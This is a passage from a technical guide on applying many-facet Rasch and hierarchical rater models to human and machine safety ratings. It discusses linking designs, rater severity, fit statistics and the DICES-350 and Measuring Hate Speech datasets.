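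The same 2,000 ratings can form a closed chain. Raters 1 and 2 both rate one set of 100 responses, raters 2 and 3 both rate another 100, and so on, until raters 10 and 1 both rate the last 100. This puts all ten raters on one scale, but errors build up along the chain. Raters 1 and 6 are five links apart in either direction, so the standard error of the estimated gap in severity between them is about 1.6 times that of a single link.

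A sparse random design also uses 2,000 ratings, but assigns each response to two random raters. Each of the 45 possible pairs of raters shares only about 22 responses, but every pair is also connected through the eight other raters, so the standard error for any pair is slightly smaller than that of a single 100-response link.

DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found a small difference in the opposite direction. With two raters per examinee, standard errors were slightly higher when each rater shared one examinee with each of many colleagues than when each shared many examinees with just two. This may be because they used the standard errors that Facets prints. Those stay the same even when groups are completely disconnected, so they cannot include all the uncertainty that builds up along a chain.

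The connected design that needs the fewest ratings uses a linking set, a group of responses that every rater judges. If all ten raters judge the same 50 responses and each of the other 950 goes to one rater, the total is 1,450 ratings. DeMars and colleagues recommend this design when most of the work can be rated only once, though standard errors were lower when every examinee had two raters. The design also suits safety work because evaluators can fill the linking set with borderline responses instead of relying on whichever responses two raters happen to share.

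| Design | Ratings | Which severities can be compared | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 10,000 | All, directly | Cost |
| Nested pairs | 2,000 | Only those of partners | Five separate scales |
| Chain | 2,000 | All | Less precise for distant raters |
| Random pairs | 2,000 | All | Most shared responses may be harmless |
| Linking set of 50 | 1,450 | All | Only one rating for most responses |

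Some plans need even fewer ratings but require a stronger assumption. In the complete data in *Judging Plans and Facets*, 12 judges each marked three essays by each of 32 students, giving 1,152 ratings. Linacre shows that 96 ratings, one per essay, can still place all the judges and students on one scale. This works because different judges mark the same student's three essays, and the analysis assumes that the student has the same ability in all three. The equivalent in safety work would be to assume that a model's responses to different prompts are equally harmful, which is usually false because a model may refuse one request and fully answer the next.

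A linking set can be fairly small if evaluators only want harm scores. *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018) simulated sparsely connected exams and found that estimates for examinees and tasks changed little when the linking set shrank. Estimates for raters changed more, so a team that wants to retrain or dismiss raters because of their severity needs more overlap.

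Plans can also become disconnected by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that this is not always obvious, even when raters change partners at every session. For example, four raters who work mornings and four who work afternoons can swap partners within their shift every day and still form two separate groups. Winsteps advises analysts to test the plan on made-up ratings first and to start the real analysis while ratings are still coming in, so they can fix a gap by moving one rater between groups for a while.

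### How 70 comments connected 11,143 annotators

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus shows how a linking set works on a large scale. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) set out to place social media comments on a continuous scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 annotators in the United States rated on ten criteria. People wrote the comments, so the corpus is evidence about the method, not about the safety of any AI model.

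A fully crossed design would have needed more than 500 million readings. Instead, each annotator read 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each read by four annotators. The other six came from a reference set that the researchers had selected to represent different levels of hatefulness. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference set of 70 comments, ten for each of seven levels. Every reference comment has more than 200 annotations, and Kennedy and colleagues report between 500 and 1,200 for each.

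Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that the ratings formed a single network. No two annotators or comments were more than six steps apart, so any two annotators could be linked through at most three comments. Each annotator's six reference comments came from six different levels, so nobody saw only harmless material. The researchers also oversampled non-reference comments that were likely to be hateful, because they estimated that under 1% of online comments are hate speech.

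The reference comments made up 23% of what annotators read. The project paid annotators $7 each, or about $78,000 in total, of which roughly $18,000 went to the reference set. With this set, the researchers could estimate each annotator's severity with a reliability of 0.94, meaning that about 94% of the variation in the estimates came from real differences between annotators. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the model treats an annotator's ten answers about one comment as independent, and they usually are not.

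The network also had to stay connected after losing many of its raters. Sachdeva and colleagues removed raters who answered erratically, worked too fast or failed other checks, which left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. Removing a quarter of the raters would have broken a simple chain into many separate pieces, but in this design the remaining raters still had the reference comments in common.

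### Do separately fitted scales share a zero?

The data on machine-written summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed had much less overlap. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 systems, counting human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Many summaries had only one rater. For the 371 that had at least two, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy.

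After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute this to some systems having had more lenient raters than others. Because each system's ratings were fitted separately, this explanation holds only if the 19 scales have the same zero point.

Fitting each system's ratings separately typically sets zero at the average severity of that system's raters. If one system had a strict rater (+1) and an average one (0), its zero would be at +0.5. If another had an average rater (0) and a lenient one (−1), its zero would be at −0.5. Summaries of equal quality from the two systems would then appear one logit apart.

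The zeros would agree if the same raters had judged every system equally strictly. That may be roughly what happened, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. But then severity would have affected every system's raw scores about equally, and correcting for it should hardly have changed the ranking. If the mix of raters differed between systems, or raters were stricter with some systems than others, the correction could matter, but there would be no reason to expect the zeros to agree. The same rater's estimated severity did vary from system to system.

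Part of the change in ranking had nothing to do with raters. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the statistical model without rater terms, one of the two human-feedback models already ranked above a system with higher raw scores.

Fitting each system separately also wasted most of the overlap between raters. A rater who scores 19 systems' summaries of one article helps to connect those systems, but only if the same analysis includes them all. Within one system's fit, the only direct links between raters are summaries that two or more of them scored. There were 371 of these across the 19 systems, or about 20 per system, to connect as many as 15 raters. Connecting 15 raters would take 14 such summaries even if the overlap were perfectly arranged.

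Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish probably could not estimate their joint model because it had a term for the system as well as a score for each summary, and each summary belongs to only one system. Adding a constant to a system's term and subtracting it from all of its summaries' scores leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, so the data cannot show how much of the quality to assign to each. Winsteps describes the same problem with a model that has one term for a student called John and another for being male. Its remedies include leaving the group out of the equation and averaging the individual scores afterwards. Doing this with the summaries would give each rater a single severity and put all 19 systems on one scale, as long as the 371 shared summaries connect the raters. Until someone runs that analysis, the new ranking is a reasonable hypothesis but not an established result.

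### Placing new raters on an existing scale

Evaluators often need to compare raters or models from different rounds of work. Anchoring does this by fixing some values at their estimates from an earlier analysis. If new raters judge responses whose harm is already known, the equation is:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = fixed harm + severity − fixed criterion difficulty − threshold_k

Because the harm scores and criterion difficulties are now fixed, the scale keeps the same zero, and the new raters' severities are comparable with the original raters'. For example, suppose a new rater judges three responses with fixed harm scores of −1, 0 and +1 on a yes/no criterion with a difficulty of 0, and flags two of them. The rater's estimated severity is +0.8, the value at which the expected number of flags is two. With three ratings, the standard error is 1.3 logits, and reducing it to 0.25 would take about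 80 ratings of similar responses.

Anchor responses need precise harm scores, and the 70 reference comments have them because so many people rated each one.

Sachdeva and Boudol used them to place nine language models on the human scale. They fixed the comments' scores and the criterion difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated how strict each model was. All nine were stricter than the median human annotator, with severities ranging from 0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to 1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about 3.6 times those of a rater at zero. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less strict (the correlation between capability and severity was −0.52).

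A single severity estimate for each rater hides large differences between criteria. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and criterion, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, all nine models were stricter than their overall severity predicted. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, they were generally more lenient than predicted. For example, 65% of human annotators considered an abusive comment telling an immigrant to learn the language dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the language models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models apply the most serious criteria literally but the general label "hate speech" broadly, perhaps because of their safety training. The models would therefore appear much stricter in an evaluation that used only the general question than in one that used only the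 question about violence.

The order of the questions also affected the results. The original form starts with sentiment and puts genocide near the end. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, most of the models became more lenient, significantly so for the four least capable. GPT-OSS 120B shifted the most. Its odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half, and its severity dropped from 0.76 to about 0.15 logits, so most of its apparent strictness came from the order of the questions. Asking the questions one at a time mostly preserved the models' ranking by strictness but raised MiniMax M2.5's severity from 0.40 to 1.03. An anchored severity is therefore valid only for the form that produced it. If a team reorders the criteria or asks them separately, its raters, human or machine, should judge the reference responses again on the new form.

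## What the model finds in safety ratings and how its fit is checked

DICES-350 is one of the few safety datasets with a fully crossed design, meaning that every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, with enough people of different ethnicities, ages and genders to compare groups.

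The form had 16 safety questions in five groups: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters answered "no", "yes" or "unsure" to each. Aroyo and colleagues computed an overall safety rating from these answers afterwards, rather than asking raters for one. They counted a reply as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question, as unsure if they gave an "unsure" but no "yes", and otherwise as safe.

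After rating finished, the DICES-350 researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters produced 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The public files still include the dropped raters, so some analyses of DICES-350 use 123 raters and others use 104.

Trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. An analysis that sets zero at the average rater would therefore use a much more lenient standard than the experts did.

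### Five raters, 100 conversations

Niu and colleagues fitted the many-facet Rasch model to a random subset of five raters and 100 conversations. Their six criteria were the five groups of questions and the computed overall rating. They scored "no" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "yes" as 2.

In one study, rater severity spanned 2.49 logits. The study calls rater R5 the most severe, at 1.66, but R5 found the least harm. With the sign reversed so that higher values mean stricter ratings, R5 is the most lenient at −1.66, and R4 is the strictest at +0.83.

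A gap of 2.49 logits multiplies the odds of the higher of two adjacent answers by 12. Going from "no" to "yes" takes two steps, so the gap multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by about 145. For a conversation with a harm score of 0, rated on the overall criterion (difficulty 0.50), R4 would call the reply unsafe 66% of the time and R5 about 1% of the time. These percentages exclude "unsure" answers and assume that the thresholds add up to zero, as they usually do.

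The conversations' harm scores ranged from −0.72 to 0.99, a spread of 1.71 logits, so these five raters differed more from one another than the 100 conversations did.

Niu and colleagues do not say whether they left out the 19 raters whose work was poor. If they drew from all 123, there was a 57% chance of including at least one of those 19. The scripts printed with their paper don't show whether they did, because they analyze a different, mostly simulated dataset of nine-point ratings of scientists. R5's ratings correlated with those of the other raters, so R5 at least did not give every conversation the same label.

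### Infit and outfit

The estimates mean little unless the ratings behave roughly as the model predicts. The usual check starts from the residual, which is the observed rating minus the expected one. On a yes/no criterion, the model predicts that the squared residual will average P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a flag. Two statistics compare the actual squared residuals with this prediction:

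- Outfit divides each squared residual by its predicted value and averages the results.
- Infit adds up all the squared residuals and divides by the sum of their predicted values.

Both equal 1 when a rater's answers vary as much as the model predicts. Values above 1 mean the answers vary more than predicted, and values below 1 mean they vary less.

Suppose a rater judges 20 borderline responses, each with a 50% chance of a flag, and 20 nearly harmless ones, each with a 5% chance. If the rater flags one of the nearly harmless responses, which is the expected number, infit and outfit are both 1.0. If the rater flags two, outfit rises to 1.47 and infit to only 1.15, because outfit is much more sensitive to flags on responses that everyone else passes. Such a flag may be a slip, or the rater may have noticed something the others missed, so someone should read the response before blaming the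 rater.

Niu and colleagues cite acceptable fit values of 0.5 to 1.5 for ordinary use and 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high. Their raters' infit values, 0.89 to 1.16, fell within both ranges. Outfit values were 0.59 to 0.84, so at least one rater's scores were too predictable for the stricter range.

They also advise that fewer than 5% of residuals should be more than two standard deviations from zero. This guideline does not suit yes/no safety ratings. When the probability of a flag is 15%, every flag is 2.4 standard deviations from its expected value, so 15% of ratings fall outside the two-standard-deviation limit even if the model is correct.

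Infit measures each rater against the noise in the whole panel, so it cannot establish Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the raters were internally consistent and disagreed because they interpreted safety differently, not because of random error. If all five raters had answered half the questions at random, the estimated differences between conversations would have shrunk, the model would have predicted more randomness, and infit would still have been close to 1.

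Other figures suggest that much of the disagreement did not come from differences in severity. Such differences could explain why pairs of raters gave exactly the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. But the average correlation between two raters' answers was also low, at 0.23 to 0.37, and correlation is unaffected by a constant difference between raters. R4 and R5, the strictest and the most lenient, had the highest average correlation of any pair.

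Agreement also depended heavily on the criterion. R2's and R4's ratings correlated at 0.79 on political affiliation and −0.17 on policy breaches. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, was 0.62 for political affiliation, 0.03 for policy breaches and 0.24 on average. To find out how much of the disagreement is random, evaluators would have to ask the same people to rate the same responses again, as Mrs Bryant did with her geometry papers.

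### How far apart the raters are

The separation index is the spread of the true values divided by the typical standard error. Niu and colleagues report an index of 11.87 for the raters, which implies a typical standard error of about 0.08 logits. The corresponding reliability is 11.87² / (1 + 11.87²) = 0.99. They conclude that the analysis can distinguish at least ten levels of severity among the raters.

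The separation index describes how many levels of severity the ratings could distinguish in a large population of raters with the same spread. Five raters can occupy at most five levels, but the index can be higher. It also grows as each rater judges more responses, because the standard errors shrink. With enough responses per rater, even trivial differences in severity produce a high separation.

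High separation among raters means that they really differ in severity. Separation among responses is more useful for a safety evaluation because it shows whether the ratings distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. Niu and colleagues report the index for raters and criteria but not for conversations. The index for conversations was probably far lower, given 30 ratings per conversation and the narrow range of harm scores.

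### "Unsure" is not halfway to "yes"

On a three-category scale, the middle answer can be the most likely one only if the first threshold is lower than the second. With the thresholds of −1 and +1 used earlier, the middle category got up to 58% of the answers. If the thresholds are reversed, with the first at +1 and the second at −1, a rater midway between them chooses the middle category 16% of the time and "no" and "yes" 42% each.

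Niu and colleagues found the second pattern. "Unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm. Raters probably used it to express doubt, which can arise whether a conversation is harmful or not, so scoring it as half a "yes" is questionable. But reversed thresholds can also simply mean that people rarely choose a category, and they occur even on scales where the middle category is clearly a middle amount. For example, partial credit was never the most likely score on one question in a Florida mathematics test.

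Niu and colleagues suggest defining "unsure" more clearly or reducing the scale to "no" and "yes". Reducing the scale for existing ratings means deciding how to treat the "unsure" answers. In DICES-350, the share of unsafe ratings would be 33% if "unsure" counted as safe, 39% if it counted as unsafe and about 35% if the analyst dropped those answers. Whether a model meets a release limit of 35% could therefore depend on this choice alone.

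### Six criteria that are really five

The model assumes local independence, which means that once we know a response's harm, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty, one rating should not help us predict another. Analysts test this by correlating the residuals of each pair of criteria. No cutoff is universal, but a correlation 0.2 above the average for all pairs suggests that the two criteria overlap.

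The overall rating in DICES violates local independence by construction. With "no", "unsure" and "yes" scored as 0, 1 and 2, it is the highest of the rater's other five scores. It adds no information, but Niu and colleagues treat it as a sixth independent judgment. A rater who answers "yes" only to misinformation gives the reply four points, two for misinformation and two for the overall rating, while a second "yes" adds only two more. Including the overall rating also makes the standard errors too small. Niu and colleagues chose grouped criteria partly to preserve local independence, so this was presumably an oversight, and they should refit the model with five criteria.

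Analysts next check dimensionality, or whether all the criteria measure the same thing. They use principal components analysis to look for patterns shared by several criteria's residuals. Each component's eigenvalue is roughly the number of criteria that share its pattern. By the rule Niu and colleagues cite, a value under 2 supports a single dimension.

They report that the first component explained 26.98% of the residual variance and treat this low figure as a sign of several dimensions. This is backwards, because a weak first component in an analysis of residuals means that little shared pattern is left over. It would suggest several dimensions if the analysis were of the ratings themselves. With six criteria, 26.98% corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 1.6, which passes their own rule.

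They also found an average residual correlation of −0.14 and inferred that some kinds of harm work as opposites. But the ratings themselves were positively correlated between criteria, at 0.21 on average. A negative residual correlation means only that the criteria were less closely related than the model predicted, and part of it comes from estimation, which makes the residuals cancel out.

Even so, Niu and colleagues are probably right that the criteria measure more than one thing. Raters agreed most about political affiliation, yet it had the weakest correlation with the total of the other criteria, at 0.14. A criterion that people can recognize but barely relates to the rest is probably measuring something different. A one-factor analysis also fitted badly, but the overall rating had a loading of 1.00, so the analysis mostly reproduced the formula for the overall rating.

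### What one harm score means when there are several harms

For a given set of raters and criteria, a Rasch harm score depends only on the number of "yes" answers, so a "yes" to the hardest criterion counts no more than a "yes" to the easiest. Suppose all the raters agree that one reply gives working instructions for a bomb and has no other fault, and that another praises a politician, recommends a brand of shoes and repeats an outdated health claim. The first reply gets a "yes" on one criterion and the second on three, so the second has the higher harm score.

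The total would be a fair measure of how bad a response is if the criteria were degrees of one thing, as insult and incitement to violence roughly are in hate speech. When the criteria are different kinds of fault, it mainly measures how many kinds the raters found.

For a release decision, it is safer to estimate a separate score for each serious kind of harm and set a limit for each. These scores are less precise, because with the DICES subset each would rest on five ratings of a conversation instead of 30. If a developer needs one number, it should choose the weights openly, because adding up the criteria also assigns weights, which nobody has defended.

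### Raters who use the scale differently

Two raters who are equally severe overall may still use a scale differently. One may give almost everything a middling score (centrality), while the other mostly uses the ends of the scale (extremity). The basic model uses the same thresholds for every rater, so Uto and Ueno warn that it fits badly when a panel includes such raters.

A version of the model with separate thresholds for each rater can describe raters who differ in how often they choose the middle category. Suppose two raters have average severity on a scale of harmless, borderline and harmful. Rater E has both thresholds at 0, and rater F has them at −2 and +2. For a response with a harm score of 2 on a criterion of difficulty 0, E answers "harmful" 87% of the time and F 50%. For a response with a harm score of −2, E answers "harmless" 87% of the time and F 50%. F therefore looks lenient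 about harmful responses and strict about harmless ones.

Wide spacing between thresholds therefore indicates centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish link centrality to wide spacing in some passages and to narrow spacing in others, but they measure it correctly, using the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds. In their data on machine-written summaries, one of the 15 raters stood out for having very widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems. They caution that many of the estimates came from small samples.

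Differences between raters at a single threshold matter most when the evaluation has a cutoff. In OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, only the step between "borderline unsafe" and "borderline safe" affected the share of safe responses. Suppose a scale has four categories from safe to unsafe, the two least safe count as violations, and an average rater's thresholds are −2, 0 and +2. That rater would report a violation half the time for a response with a harm score of 0. A rater with the same overall severity but thresholds at −2.5, +1 and +1.5 would report one only 29% of the time. A rater who knows where the cutoff is might show this pattern, for example because they are reluctant to fail a model.

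A 2026 conference paper on essay marking, *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, adds a term for each combination of rater and threshold. In simulations and real essay ratings, differences in rater severity at particular categories affected who passed, and ignoring them biased the estimates of overall severity. Evaluators who use a cutoff should therefore check each rater's severity at that threshold, provided there are enough ratings on both sides to estimate it. The problem doesn't arise with a yes/no criterion, because its only threshold is the cutoff.

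### Why more raters seem to give unlimited precision

When raters judge a response on one criterion and that response has its own harm score, they are all judging the same thing, so it is reasonable to treat their ratings as independent once severity is known. This assumption fails when one score summarizes several things. If 50 raters agree that a reply contains misinformation, they have established one fact about it, but its bias or politics remains as uncertain as before. Likewise, 50 raters can establish that one response is harmful and still know little about how the AI model answers other prompts.

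Standard errors can be much too small if an analysis treats all the ratings as independent. Suppose that the harmfulness of a model's responses has a variance of 1 around the model's average, and that individual ratings have a variance of 1 around each response's harmfulness. With J responses and R raters for each, the variance of the model's average score is 1/J + 1/(J × R), but treating the ratings as independent gives 2/(J × R).

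| Responses | Raters per response | Correct standard error | Standard error if all ratings were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Adding raters can't reduce the correct standard error below 0.32, because there are still only ten responses. Twenty ratings of twenty different responses give a slightly more precise estimate than 100 ratings of ten responses.

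Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, identify a fault in the many-facet Rasch model as exam boards use it. As more raters score the same answers, the model's estimate of a student's ability appears to become infinitely precise, even though the student has answered no more questions.

### The hierarchical rater model

Patz and colleagues' remedy is to split the process into two stages. For a safety evaluation of an AI model, these would be:

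1. The model's harmfulness and the prompt determine an "ideal rating" for each response, which is the rating that a perfectly consistent rater with no bias would give. An ordinary Rasch model without raters describes this stage.
2. Each rater tries to report the ideal rating and sometimes misses. The probability that a rater chooses category k is proportional to exp(−(k − ideal − shift)² / (2 × variability²)).

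The shift is the rater's bias in scale points. On a harm scale, a positive shift means a strict rater; in the original, high scores are good, so a negative shift means a strict rater. The variability is how inconsistent the rater is. If the ideal rating is 1 on a scale of 0 to 2, a rater with no shift and a variability of 0.4 answers 1 about 92% of the time. With a shift of +0.3, the same rater answers 1 about 77% of the time and 2 about 22%.

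Extra raters help establish the ideal rating of each response. Once that is known, further ratings of that response add nothing, and the remaining uncertainty about the AI model depends on the number of responses. The standard error cannot fall below what a perfect rater would have achieved.

Patz and colleagues first compared the two models on simulated marks for 500 students, with three raters and five questions. For the student in the middle of the group, the 95% interval was 1.3 logits wide under the Rasch model and 2.2 under the hierarchical one. The Rasch model also pulled its estimates for the strongest and weakest students too far towards the middle, which Patz and colleagues attribute to unreliable raters. The simulation favoured the hierarchical model because they had used it to generate the marks.

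They then analyzed a real test, in which 38 raters scored 557 Florida pupils' answers to 11 mathematics questions and each answer received six ratings. For five pupils, they report how the hierarchical model's 95% interval changed as they added data. The average widths were:

| Questions | Ratings per answer | Average width of the interval (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.47 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.71 |
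| 11 | 6 | 1.69 |

Using more questions narrowed the intervals by nearly a third, but tripling the ratings hardly changed them. This may be partly because the extra ratings came from different ways of dividing the work among raters, which gave slightly different results.

The hierarchical model fitted the Florida data far better than the Rasch model did. Its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, was 35,198, compared with 55,667 for the Rasch model. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 10 already counts as strong evidence. But the hierarchical model also lets raters differ in consistency, which the fitted Rasch model does not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling dependence.

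In a separate simulation, Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that the hierarchical model estimated ability more accurately than a model that ignored raters. However, hierarchical models are harder to fit. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021) note in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* that suitable models for many raters and questions quickly become demanding or even infeasible to compute.

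Judging a rater's consistency also requires several ratings per response. With two ratings per response, one Florida rater looked almost perfectly consistent, with a variability of 0.05. With six, the estimate rose to 0.37, which was ordinary for that panel. Many safety evaluations have only two or three ratings per response, so their raters could also appear more consistent than they are.

Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, objects that the model's second stage treats raw categories as evenly spaced and ignores the ends of the scale. For example, a very lenient exam marker's most likely score could be above the maximum. The model leaves out these impossible scores, so it estimates lenient raters as more lenient than they are and severe raters as more severe.

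Linacre also asks a more basic question, whether raters are meant to act as independent experts or as scoring machines. The many-facet model is appropriate for independent experts, because each has a legitimate view and every rating adds new information. If raters should instead all produce the same answer, further ratings only check whether they are scoring correctly. In practice, exam boards ask raters both to use their expertise and to conform, and safety teams often do the same. The hierarchical model treats raters more like scoring machines than many of these teams would like, because it assumes that every response has an ideal rating. It also infers that rating from the panel's own answers, so a mistake that most raters share becomes part of the ideal.

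The two views disagree about what extra raters reveal about a response, but under both, ten responses are a small sample of an AI model's behaviour. A team that wants to keep the simpler Rasch model can estimate a harm score for each response, average the scores, and calculate the standard error of the average from the spread of the scores. This counts 50 ratings of one response as one response rather than 50, and it works when the responses are a random sample and the rater severities are well estimated.

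## Raters who are stricter on some content than on other content

A single severity per rater assumes that the rater is equally strict about everything. Analysts can relax this assumption by adding a term for each combination of rater and topic:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = harm + severity + interaction − criterion difficulty

The interaction is how much stricter the rater is on that topic than on average. The same kind of term also works for criteria, the AI models under evaluation and time periods.

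### One correction, two wrong answers

Suppose raters G and H judge medical advice and swearing. On medical advice, G's severity is +1 and H's is −1. On swearing, both have a severity of 0. Averaged across the two types of content, G's severity is therefore +0.5 and H's is −0.5.

A model without interactions would put the gap between them at about 1 logit, roughly the average of the 2-logit gap on medical advice and the zero gap on swearing. It would then subtract half a logit from G's judgments and add half a logit to H's, whatever the topic. For responses with a true harm score of 0, the results are:

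| Topic | Rater | Severity on this topic | Chance of a flag | Harm score after the single correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | G | +1 | 73% | +0.5 |
| Medical advice | H | −1 | 27% | −0.5 |
| Swearing | G | 0 | 50% | −0.5 |
| Swearing | H | 0 | 50% | +0.5 |

All four harm scores should be 0, but the correction removes only half the gap between the raters on medical advice and creates a new gap on swearing.

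If each rater judges equal numbers of responses on both topics, these errors cancel out in an AI model's overall score but not in its score for medical advice, which may be the one that matters for a release decision.

The interactions must sum to zero across each rater's topics and across the raters on each topic, because otherwise the model could not separate them from severity and harm. If G and H were both too strict about medical advice, the model's harm estimates for the medical responses would be too high.

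### Real and false findings

Educational researchers call this pattern differential rater functioning. In *Rater effects*, Eckes describes it as a rater switching between strictness and leniency depending on an identifiable factor, such as the type of task or the subgroup of examinees.

To test for such differences in strictness, the analyst fits the ordinary model, holds its estimates fixed and then estimates the interactions. Dividing an interaction by its standard error gives a t value, and a common rule is to investigate any value beyond ±2. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes did this for the German writing exam. Of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion, 10 had values beyond ±2, about four times as many as chance would produce. Of the 611 combinations of rater and examinee, 24 did, slightly fewer than chance would produce. The raters' strictness therefore depended on the criterion,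 but there was no sign that they favoured particular examinees.

However, with so few ratings per examinee, the test could easily have missed favouritism. For example, one rater gave an examinee 12 points where the model predicted 9.1. The interaction was 3.57 logits, which multiplies the odds of the higher of two adjacent scores by about 35. But it came from only three ratings, so its standard error was 1.16 and its p-value was 0.09.

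In safety ratings, rater-by-topic interactions are harder to detect when flags are rare. If a rater flags 20% of the responses on a topic, it takes about 200 ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-logit interaction. If the rater flags 5%, it takes about 660. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects*, a 2026 article, also warns that sparse ratings make rater effects harder to detect.

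Running many tests also produces many false alarms. Testing 100 raters on seven topics means 700 tests, of which about 35 would be significant at the 5% level even if no rater's severity really varied by topic. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a result here would need a t value of about 4 to count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding and limits the expected share of false findings among the results it flags. Eckes recommends a correction of this kind.

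A real interaction between a rater and one topic can also create false interactions on other topics. Suppose a rater is 1.5 logits stricter than average on one of three topics and average on the other two. The rater's overall severity is then +0.5, so the interactions are +1.0 on the first topic and −0.5 on each of the others, which makes the rater look lenient on two topics where their severity is average.

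Wind (2022), in *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning*, calls such false findings artificial and notes that sparse designs can make them worse. To address them, Wind adapts a sequential test from research on test questions. In such tests, the analyst typically gives the largest interaction its own term, refits the model and retests the rest. In the example, this would bring the other two interactions back to zero. The method was more accurate in simulations, and on real writing scores it led to different conclusions about which raters had a problem. With only two topics, though, no test can show whether G is too strict about medicine or too lenient about swearing.

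### Race and topic in DICES-350

In October 2025, Niu and colleagues reported a second analysis of DICES-350, this time using the overall ratings from all 104 raters. The 21 Asian raters called 39.1% of replies unsafe, the 25 White raters 28.7%, and the other 58, who included Black, Latino and multiracial raters, 33.9%.

Niu and colleagues call their model a many-facet Rasch model. More precisely, it is a logistic mixed model, which treats the raters and conversations as random samples and estimates average differences between groups. It predicts whether a rating is "unsafe" from race, gender, topic, and the interactions of race and gender with topic. The main results were:

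| Term | Estimate (logits) | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| White raters compared with Asian raters | −1.05 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| Other raters compared with Asian raters | −0.73 | 0.38 | 0.059 |
| Other raters, miscellaneous topics | +0.57 | 0.23 | 0.013 |
| White raters, health | +0.68 | 0.39 | 0.076 |
| Other raters, politics | +0.47 | 0.25 | 0.062 |

Three of the five estimates are not significant at the conventional 5% level. Because the model includes interactions, the first two rows describe only the baseline topic, gender and sexuality, and the interaction must be added for any other topic. White raters were therefore 1.05 logits more lenient than Asian raters about gender and sexuality, and 0.37 logits more lenient about health. The positive health term means only that the gap was smaller. Similarly, Niu and colleagues describe the other raters as stricter about politics, but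 by their estimates these raters were 0.26 logits more lenient than Asian raters on that topic.

The evidence that racial differences depend on the topic is weak. With three groups and seven topics, the model has 12 race-by-topic terms. Even if none of these effects were real, at least one term would have a p-value of 0.013 or lower about 15% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.004 or lower. The model also has no term for an individual rater's strictness on a topic, so the standard errors of the race-by-topic terms are probably too small.

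The regression also seems to have used fewer ratings than the 36,400 in the title figures. Two standard measures of fit, BIC and AIC, differ by k × (ln n − 2), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of ratings. The reported difference is 216.3 and the model as written has 30 parameters, so n is almost exactly 10,000. Niu and colleagues presumably fitted the model to a sample of the ratings, and using all of them could change which terms are significant.

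They also conclude that gender and sexuality was the hardest topic to assess, based on raters flagging it least. A low flag rate does not show that a topic is hard to assess, since the chatbot may have said fewer unsafe things about it. Disagreement between raters would be better evidence. The comparison is also unreliable for rare topics such as violence, which was the subject of only three or four conversations (1%).

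Niu and colleagues simulated teams of three to ten raters by drawing repeatedly from the real ratings. Average "reliability" rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten. These percentages measure agreement in the simulation, not reliability. Two raters who each flagged 34% of replies at random would agree 55% of the time. Average agreement between pairs of raters should not depend on team size, so the increase probably came from the mix of raters or from the majority votes that the simulation also used.

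More diverse teams had higher agreement (a correlation of 0.58), but larger teams were also more diverse. The simulation therefore does not establish that diversity raises reliability, or that eight to ten raters are enough.

### Judging speech about one's own group

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, asked whether people are stricter about hate speech that targets a group they belong to. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which annotators reported their own race and identified the groups that each comment targeted.

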